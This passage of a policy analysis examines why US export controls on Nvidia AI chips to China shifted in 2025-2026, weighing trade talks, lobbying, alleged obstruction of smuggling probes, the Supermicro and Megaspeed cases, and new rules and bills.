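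Nvidia also committed $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom in October 2025. The company said the donation was independent of any business interests. Accounts belonging to Trump bought up to $1 million worth of Nvidia shares on 6 January 2026, about a week before the H200 rule came out. Trump's representatives said that independent managers made the purchases. The shares cannot have motivated the December decision unless Trump already planned to buy them, and nothing public suggests that he did. As YAC News points out, the available documents show the payments, meetings and approvals but no agreement linking them, and no official has alleged one.

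AMD's treatment is some evidence that the government was not doing Nvidia a special favour. The government restricted AMD's MI308 in April, allowed it again in the summer and asked for the same 15 per cent, although AMD had none of the publicity that surrounded Huang's meetings. But it would have been hard to license one American company and refuse its smaller competitor, so AMD may have benefited from Huang's efforts.

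Nvidia also failed to get permission to sell a version of Blackwell in China, its main goal, and it had to hand over part of its revenue. Its opposition to the GAIN AI Act was more successful, but the White House opposed that bill too. Huang's access seems to have got him a hearing and better terms, but the public evidence does not show that it let him choose the policy.

### Chips for rare earths

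China processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers use in products such as the strong magnets inside electric motors, aircraft and weapons. On 4 April 2025, China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, much as the United States did for chips. Within weeks, some Western car factories were running short of magnets.

The two governments agreed to a truce in Geneva in May, but each soon accused the other of breaking it. In late May, the United States stopped companies from selling chip-design software to China. Negotiators met again in London in June, and the United States lifted the restriction in early July. The H20 decision came less than two weeks later.

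Two cabinet members connected the H20 to these talks. Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London. No official spoke as directly about Nvidia's lobbying or donations, so trade is the best documented of the six explanations for July.

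Both men had a reason to describe the sales this way, since a concession sounds better if it won something in return. Beijing's behaviour also raises doubts, because within weeks it was telling Chinese companies to halt their H20 orders, which is odd if it had bargained for the chips. It may have cared less about the H20 than about establishing that Washington would negotiate over export controls at all. Or American officials may have decided to reopen sales for other reasons and added the chips to the deal afterwards.

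In late July the *Financial Times* reported that the administration had frozen new technology restrictions on China to protect the talks. If so, trade can explain why controls were not tightened as well as why some were loosened. The September rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies seems to contradict this report, but China responded on 9 October with much broader controls on rare earths, and the rule lasted only until the next truce. American officials probably learned from this that a new restriction could provoke damaging retaliation.

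The software restriction and the subsidiaries rule also help to separate the trade explanation from the lobbying one. Washington relaxed both measures when it made progress with Beijing. Huang's meetings cannot easily explain this, because Nvidia does not sell chip-design software and the subsidiaries rule made little difference to AI chips.

The trade explanation is weaker for the H200. The truce was already five weeks old. Trump wrote that he had told Xi about the decision and that Xi had "responded positively", but he announced no Chinese concession in return. Trump may have wanted to keep relations friendly before a planned visit to Beijing, but that explanation is harder to test than a bargain because almost any friendly decision would fit it.

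### Who could act alone

A president who wants to sell more chips can have BIS grant licences. Congress can vote to block major arms sales, which the law requires the president to report to it, but it has no regular way to stop a particular chip licence. A hardware mandate, by contrast, needs approval from a committee and both chambers, agreement between the chambers on a final text, and the president's signature. If a bill had a 70 per cent chance at each of these five stages, it would have a 17 per cent chance of becoming law (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

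In 2025, Trump changed H20 policy within a few months and announced the H200 decision in a social media post, while neither the Chip Security Act nor the GAIN AI Act became law.

The president can tighten export controls as easily as he can loosen them. BIS restricted the H20 and imposed the subsidiaries rule without waiting for Congress, and it could have required location checks in the same way. The president's power to act alone therefore explains why the decisions were quick and easy to reverse, but not why most of them favoured sales. It also made access to him more valuable, because Huang had to persuade only the president, while supporters of location checks had to persuade several hundred members of Congress.

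### What happened inside Commerce

The Commerce Department promoted and licensed exports, and it also held most of the government's information about smuggling. If senior officials slowed investigations, Congress and the public would have seen fewer cases and might have underestimated the problem.

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (3 December 2026) relied on four unnamed people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm. Its central claim, quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), was that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. Investigators allegedly became so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they took cases to the FBI.

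Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026), a summary of the CBS report, quotes a source who said there had been "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and outside companies. The source alleged that the cases were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Huang and general counsel Tim Teter. A former law enforcement official said the Supermicro case, which later became a $2.5 billion prosecution, had begun at Commerce. A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation of interference "completely false", and Nvidia did not respond to CBS.

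Bloomberg and the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia had been in contact with officials about an investigation into whether the Singapore start-up Megaspeed had sent chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. The Commerce and Justice departments later confirmed part of the timeline in a joint statement. According to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026), the departments said that Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June.

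The rest of the sequence comes mostly from unnamed sources. In the summer of 2025 Teter reportedly called Kessler to ask whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive with whom Jensen Huang has since admitted an affair. Nvidia says Teter did not know about the affair when he called. In the following weeks, BIS staff allegedly had to send all requests about Nvidia through Kessler. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) also mentions an order not to name Megaspeed in outside communications.

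In August, Teter emailed the agents on the case and said that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them. According to an unnamed Commerce official cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, the agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". The official also said that Kessler had not told the agents to share information with Nvidia. If this is right, the agents remained free to refuse the company's approach.

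Nvidia and its critics disagree about the purpose of these contacts. The company says Teter wanted to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), two Republican committee chairmen who had questioned Teter under oath said Nvidia had approached the government in response to Alice Huang's request for information about Singapore's investigation. Teter denied trying to intimidate anyone and said he had acted in Nvidia's interests, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

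The Commerce investigation stopped late in 2025, and the order of events fits two explanations. Headlines such as *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggest that Teter's intervention was the cause. The same *New York Times* reporting also contained a more ordinary explanation, that the Justice Department was taking over the case and so had asked Commerce to pause. Prosecutors often do this when a regulatory matter becomes criminal.

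Singapore also complained about a lack of American help. CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months* reports, citing sources, that Singapore kept Alice Huang's passport for eight months and asked Washington to assist Singapore's inquiry, but received little help. American agents and Singaporean officials had cooperated earlier, on a joint check of Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore made its request in September, after the alleged order about contacts with Nvidia, but that order is only one possible reason for the poor response.

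Trump gave the allegations some support when he said of Lutnick on 16 November 2026, "He might have delayed it." But he gave no details and was defending Lutnick at the time.

Other evidence counts against a general cover-up. A BIS enforcement agent took part in the Houston announcement in December 2025, and Kessler had told Congress publicly that smuggling was happening. A BIS spokesman also said enforcement was at an all-time high. That could be true even if the Nvidia cases stalled, because BIS enforces controls on many other goods and countries.

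A staff shortage may have contributed too. But at the bureau's average of 23 cases per field agent, 55 investigations would be a normal load for two or three people. Chip cases that cross several borders probably take much more work than average, but a staff shortage still does not easily explain why nearly all of the investigations would have stopped. Bad management is another possibility. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials complained of "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick as well as failures to act on evidence.

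Even if the allegations are true, they probably do not explain the H20 decision. Teter's call came the same summer as the decision, and the reported order to BIS staff came after the call. The stalled investigations would not have kept Kessler or Lutnick from knowing about the smuggling. If BIS had 50 or 60 cases open, its leaders knew more about smuggling than anyone outside the agency, and the administration chose to sell chips anyway.

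Secrecy could have mattered more in Congress. *Crisis exploitation* (2009), by Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell, examines how politicians fight over how serious a crisis was and who was to blame. People in office often present it as an unfortunate incident, while their critics present it as proof that the policy or the leaders must change.

In 2025 critics had to answer Huang's and Sacks's reassurances with court filings, press reports and very rough estimates. A list of 50 or 60 open federal investigations would have been far more persuasive while negotiators decided what to put in that autumn's defence bill. Such a list might not have changed the result, since the White House would still have opposed new limits on sales.

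### The records that would settle it

The clearest case is the rule on subsidiaries, which the administration suspended because of the trade truce. For the H20, the trade talks, Huang's lobbying and the fear of Huawei all pushed in the same direction within about two months, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. The evidence for trade is the strongest because cabinet members said it mattered. For the H200, lobbying and the fear of Huawei explain more than trade does, but nobody outside the White House can say which of those two mattered more.

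The American negotiators' notes from London would help explain the H20 decision. If the negotiators promised China the chips in June, Huang's July meeting could have affected only the timing or the terms. If the notes don't mention the H20, Lutnick and Bessent were probably describing a bargain they had put together afterwards. For the H200, the most useful documents would be the options advisers gave Trump and the intelligence estimates of Huawei's production. An estimate from before Huang's meeting on 3 December would be more informative than one officials wrote to justify the decision.

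The allegations about Commerce should be easier to check, because BIS's case files should show when each Nvidia investigation slowed down, who ordered the slowdown and why. If most of the investigations stalled before Teter called Kessler, the call was not the cause. If cases about other goods stalled at the same rate, the problem was more likely poor management than protection of Nvidia. The Justice Department's request for a pause and any written order about contacts with the company would show whether the Megaspeed case was unusual.

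Congressional investigators have begun to collect some of this evidence. Huang and Teter have testified under oath. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang accepted that the government needs to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules. The chairmen also complained that he could not recall basic facts, which is one reason documents would be better evidence than more interviews.

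Senior Democrats on two other committees opened their own investigation of the administration's dealings with Nvidia in November 2026, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that they want to know whether the company's contacts influenced the Commerce inquiry. The judge in the Houston smuggling case briefly demanded White House records that might have contained some of the answers.

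## How the Supermicro and Megaspeed affairs changed the argument in 2026

The events of 2026 help test these explanations. In March, prosecutors announced a smuggling case about sixteen times as large as the biggest American one of 2025, but the administration kept licensing chips for China. In November, Jensen Huang resigned over a scandal involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, and within about a week the administration issued a broad new export rule.

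### Supermicro and the letter about Huang

On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. That sum would buy about 108,000 H100s at the price per chip in the Houston case, though complete servers cost more per chip.

The accusation also did more damage to the existing system of checks than the earlier ones had, because prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server company itself, whereas in the Houston case an outsider had lied to a server company. A server maker chooses its customers and keeps the delivery records, so officials who rely on its paperwork have little protection if its own people are smuggling. The charges against the co-founder are unproven, but a contractor linked to the company pleaded guilty to export conspiracy in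 October, which makes it hard to argue that nothing happened.

Axios reported that the case challenged the industry's claim that nobody was smuggling on a massive scale. Leland Miller of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, saw "enormous desperation" for advanced chips in China's technology industry. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Chinese users should never have H200 or Blackwell chips. Miller's inference is sound, but Mast's does not follow from the case, because Nvidia also cites strong Chinese demand as a reason to sell. Nvidia called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective". If the charges are true, those mechanisms took effect only after smugglers had moved a very large number of servers.

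Four days after the charges, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate Huang's public remarks. According to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026), they wanted to know whether his 2025 denial that chips were being diverted, and his assurance that buyers monitored themselves, had misled officials and influenced their decision to license chips for China.

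Huang's denial probably did not mislead the regulators. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had said publicly in 2025 that smuggling was a fact, and his agents had open cases. The denial could more easily have misled investors and members of Congress, who had no access to the case files. The senators had also sent their request to Lutnick, who had defended the H20 sales himself and would have been investigating whether Nvidia had misled his own department.

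The administration did not restrict sales in response to the Supermicro case. It kept the case-by-case policy for the H200 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had adopted in January, licensed more Chinese buyers in July, and let the first deliveries go ahead in August. This suggests that the amount of smuggling did not determine White House policy.

### How Megaspeed got its chips

Megaspeed was a much stranger company than Supermicro. McGuire (2026) sets out its history in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing partly on the *New York Times*. In November 2023, a newly incorporated Singapore entity took over Megaspeed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, the executive who ran Megaspeed. This was three weeks after the Commerce Department extended the chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Four days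 after the takeover, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, enough to buy about 250 H100s at the Houston price. It still got a commitment from Alibaba to be its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company.

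Megaspeed could have evaded the controls either by sending chips on to China or by being a Chinese company behind a Singaporean front. In the second case, its suppliers would have needed licences even for chips that never left a data centre in Malaysia. McGuire's evidence is mostly about this second possibility, and it is suggestive but not conclusive, because a start-up can raise a lot of money quickly once a customer like Alibaba has signed up. A location check could have found chips in China but not revealed who controlled Megaspeed. If Megaspeed was Singaporean and kept the chips outside China, renting them to Alibaba was broadly legal.

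The press first reported in October 2025 that American officials were looking into Megaspeed. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company by then, but McGuire writes that it reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Suppliers could sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls did not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

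The October reports had no visible effect on policy. Two months later, President Trump approved sales of the H200.

### The scandal of November 2026

In November 2026 the story became a personal one. Reporters revealed that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He resigned, and 11 days later he was back as chief executive, according to Chow (2026), in *6 Questions About Jensen Huang's Stunning Return as Nvidia CEO*.

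The affair matters to export policy because it gave Huang a possible conflict of interest over a customer under investigation. CBS News reported that he told senators it lasted from late 2024 to late 2025 or early 2026. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, during that period, which counts against the suspicion that he protected her company. But Nvidia had a strong reason to stop selling by then, because federal investigators had asked for its records the month before.

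On 17 November the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. They said Commerce opened its 2024 investigation after its own monitoring showed suspicious activity, and that Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation after the joint check of June 2025, when agents interviewed Alice Huang. The departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) had reported no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of 11 November.

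The departments also defended their wider record, saying that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars. Those figures counter the claim that prosecutors ignored smuggling, though the Supermicro case accounts for most of the money. If a source who spoke to CBS News was right that BIS once had 50 or 60 cases involving Nvidia chips, only about one in nine had led to public charges. The departments also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in financial penalties over the Biden administration. That figure covers every kind of export control case, and a single large settlement, such as the $140 million one over chip-design software, can change it a great deal.

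Trump supported Huang throughout. He said he had spoken "directly" to Nvidia's board and called its decision to bring Huang back "correct and proper", according to The New Indian Express' *AI and spies* (2026). Huang later disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance offered to let administration officials reassure the board about Huang's return.

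### What Huang told the Senate

Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026. Two days later he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He said he did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted any, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would.

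These were statements of belief, which makes them hard to disprove. They are also difficult to reconcile with Huang's account of why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. He told Senator Mike Rounds that inspectors had visited Megaspeed's data centres and came away thinking that it "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Nvidia could not be sure that the chips were there without seeing inside those boxes. Nvidia says it later found chips in other warehouses, which would support Huang if it published a count.

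Warren called Huang's 2025 denial a lie, and Huang said it was not. According to McGuire, Huang also testified that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China. That date is too imprecise to show whether he was already aware of this when he made the denial in Taipei in May 2025.

Another of Huang's answers may be easier to check. Warren asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling. He replied, "Not that I recall," and said that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement body had asked him to keep or hand over records. According to the joint statement, however, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records on Megaspeed. Huang may have thought the question was about him personally, or may not have counted Commerce as law enforcement, but Nvidia's correspondence should show what he knew about the request.

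Warren also quoted Trump as saying he had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by anyone, and asked how that fit with an investigation. Both could be true if prosecutors had only suspicions so far. But Trump was vouching for the outcome of a criminal investigation that his Justice Department had said two weeks earlier was under way.

McGuire thought the hearings should mainly establish how many chips had gone to Megaspeed or other suspected front companies, but Huang did not say. Without that number, it is impossible to tell whether Megaspeed was a bigger leak than the Supermicro scheme or mostly a rental business with suspicious owners. McGuire nevertheless called the affair a "massive compliance failure" and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

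The committee's leaders disagreed somewhat about who was at fault. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, focused on whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology. Warren, the senior Democrat, also asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). After the questioning, the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear on 17 December. He wrote on social media that he would appear.

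### The rules of May and November

BIS made two changes to its controls on third countries in 2026. The guidance of 31 May came ten weeks after the Supermicro charges, but it only confirmed the existing licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. Its main effect was that sellers could no longer claim to be confused about the end of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The second, much larger change was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

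According to Morrison Foerster, computing power counts as significant when its total performance score is above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A developer that rented 2,048 H100s at one site, the number of chips DeepSeek said it used for R1's base model, would be at 2.7 times the limit.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work over a network. A Chinese company could therefore try to rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It could work well for running trained models, because each site can answer its own customers. The rule also exempts recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media companies use, and an operator may find it hard to tell what a customer is running.

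McGuire writes that the rule prohibited China from renting large quantities of chips it could not buy. The rule's text is less strict, because BIS will review licence applications case by case. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. How much computing power China loses will depend on how many licences BIS grants, as it did with the H20. The loss could be large, since ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2025, considerably more than smugglers had brought into the country.

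The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw an unacceptable risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. For example, Microsoft could still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a new Singaporean company with $5.7 million in the bank would need one to buy chips there. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

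A third part makes it harder for shell companies to get AI chips made at foreign factories, the method Huawei reportedly used at TSMC. McGuire describes this as restoring Biden-era restrictions that officials had not fully enforced.

In the same document, BIS formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration had now brought back licence requirements for the countries where the smuggling risk seemed highest, eighteen months after dropping the Biden administration's limits on most of the world. This was more precise than a cap on about 120 countries, and it did not affect most honest buyers. But BIS will have to process the additional applications, and it still depends on sellers and data centres to investigate their own customers, which had failed with Megaspeed. McGuire also described the gap that let suppliers sell to Aivres inside the United States as still open on 5 December.

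Companies may challenge parts of the rule, and the public can comment on it until January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims in the rule about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". If BIS is right about those deals, some of the renting that most lawyers considered legal in 2025 may have been illegal.

### Three bills in search of a defence bill

Senators and representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, the month of the Supermicro charges. The case may have helped the bill, but its sponsors had already been gathering support for ten months.

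The bill's prospects improved in July. Chow (2026), in the *South China Morning Post* article *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, cited reports that senators would add it to the NDAA, the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. A Chinese embassy spokesman said Beijing "firmly" rejected such provisions and warned of damage to supply chains. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text. They had removed the GAIN AI Act at that stage a year earlier.

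| Bill | What it would do | Progress by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require exporters to have a way of checking whether chips have gone to forbidden destinations | Introduced May 2025; House committee 42–0 in March 2026; planned for the Senate defence bill in July |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months | Planned for the Senate defence bill in July |
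| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking machines, including a ban on sending China the Dutch company ASML's immersion lithography machines | Planned for the Senate defence bill in July |
| Remote access bill | Bring rented computing power under export control law | House 369–22 in January 2026; the November rule covers much of the same ground |

As McGuire describes it, the AI OVERWATCH Act would not affect H200 sales, so it falls far short of Mast's demand that no American AI chips go to China. The Act would still matter because in 2025 only the president's decision kept Blackwell chips off the Chinese market, and he could have reversed that decision in a social media post.

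The MATCH Act is the best answer supporters of the controls have given to the substitution argument. If denying China Nvidia's chips drives customers to Huawei, Congress can also make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to manufacture chips. McGuire calls immersion lithography machines the most sophisticated chipmaking tool China still has access to. The act would work only if the Dutch government cooperated or Washington forced compliance, and it would give Beijing another reason to invest in its own machines.

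The most important open question about the Chip Security Act was whether the final text would keep the committee version's requirement to report failed checks or adopt Bill Huizenga's softer wording, which left the matter to the Commerce Department. Huizenga's wording looked like sensible flexibility when he proposed it in June, but supporters of the bill had good reason to prefer the requirement after sources accused Commerce Secretary Lutnick and his deputies of obstructing smuggling investigations, which his spokesman denied.

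On 5 December McGuire thought Congress would probably pass all three measures by the end of the year. Trump's position was less clear. Two days earlier, The Washington Sun had published an article headlined *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. To block a provision in the defence bill, a president has to veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed it in 2020, and Congress overrode him. The White House can more easily ask negotiators to leave the provision out.

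The bills also had little time left, because any that had not passed when Congress ended in early January 2027 would lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again. This would be less of a setback than usual, because the Democrats had won both chambers in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need the president's signature.

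### Why policy moved in November

The amount of smuggling does not explain the new rule well. The Supermicro charges came eight months earlier and involved more money than any previous case, yet the administration responded by licensing more sales. Megaspeed is even stronger evidence because it was under suspicion in both 2025 and 2026. Policy loosened after the public learned in October 2025 that officials were investigating the company, then tightened after its connection to Huang became public in November 2026. Over that period, the estimated number of missing chips changed much less than the political risk of doing nothing.

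Huang's sworn testimony cannot explain the rule either, because he testified two weeks after it took effect. The elections of 3 November are a more plausible explanation, since they meant the Democrats would soon be able to issue subpoenas in both chambers. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS published the rule amid predictions of intense congressional oversight. But the elections and the scandal came about a week apart, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

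However, officials must have begun work on the rule before the scandal broke, because they could hardly have written such a long and technical regulation in the few days that followed. The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), calls the rule "long-awaited", and the House had voted for controls on remote access by a huge margin in January. The scandal more likely determined when officials published the rule, and possibly how strict they made it. Morrison Foerster says lawyers had generally expected some of the changes but not others.

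The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally say that someone else wrote their regulations. The White House may have wanted to keep the rule away from the Commerce Department, which was under suspicion, or BIS may have wanted the industry to know whom to blame. Either explanation would suggest that Commerce's handling of chip policy had been one of the obstacles in 2025.

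The evidence on Nvidia's influence is mixed. Officials published the rule while Huang was out of office, when the company was least able to object. But the rule stayed in force after he returned a week later with the president's help. His access to Trump apparently helped him personally much more than it helped Nvidia's customers in Malaysia.

The rule restricts Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries, but it left the licensing policy for the H200 unchanged. Trade with China may explain why, since Trump had personally discussed the H200 with Xi Jinping. Losing rented chips would still hurt Chinese developers, so fear of Beijing's reaction was no longer preventing all new restrictions, as it reportedly had in the summer of 2025.

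The best explanation is the president's power to act alone. The administration issued its rule within days of the scandal, while the Chip Security Act was still pending after 19 months, despite a unanimous committee vote and widespread anger at Nvidia. In 2026, the president gained a reason to use this power to tighten the controls.

The scandal also changed who took the blame. In 2025 the White House could blame anonymous smugglers, a problem that called only for more arrests. By late 2026 people were blaming Nvidia and the government itself. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". A new rule might address that accusation in a way that arresting another freight forwarder would not.

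### The case for selling after the scandal

Supporters of sales have largely given up one of their two arguments from 2025, that there is no evidence of diversion. That claim is hard to repeat now that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told a Senate committee that he believes diversion is happening. Huang now says that Nvidia did not knowingly sell to smugglers, and that chips are difficult to track when they pass through server makers, data centres and cloud companies. He is right about the difficulty of tracking, which is also one of the main arguments for a location check.

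Nvidia has moved closer to its opponents on this point. Huang told senators that the company had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", and had created new posts to oversee compliance and national security. When Nvidia confirmed a year earlier that it had built location software, it presented the software mainly as a way for customers to monitor their machines. The disagreement is now more about whether the law should require chips to report their location than whether they can. Nvidia would prefer a system it controls, but a voluntary system gives officials no right to know which customers have turned it off.

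Warren asked Huang whether Nvidia's licence applications had understated the risk that China's armed forces would use its chips. Huang also kept to a narrower claim here, replying that the company had argued the armed forces were unlikely to depend on American technology. That argument predicts that the Chinese military will be cautious, and it offers little reassurance about military researchers who need a few hundred chips for one project and do not mind where they come from.

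Others have made a procedural argument. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), by a former Republican congressman, urges Congress to keep the defence bill free of measures that would harm the AI chip industry. Supporters of this argument don't have to defend Nvidia's conduct. The argument also targets the stage at which the bills are most vulnerable, because negotiators can drop a provision without anyone having to vote against it.

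The Megaspeed scandal left the substitution argument intact because it gave no evidence about whether Huawei will catch up. The argument may soon face a better test. Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China the day after the new rule came out, and the rule also threatens the supply of rented chips. If Huang was right in 2025, Chinese developers should now switch to Huawei chips with little delay to their work. Early signs suggest otherwise. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad.
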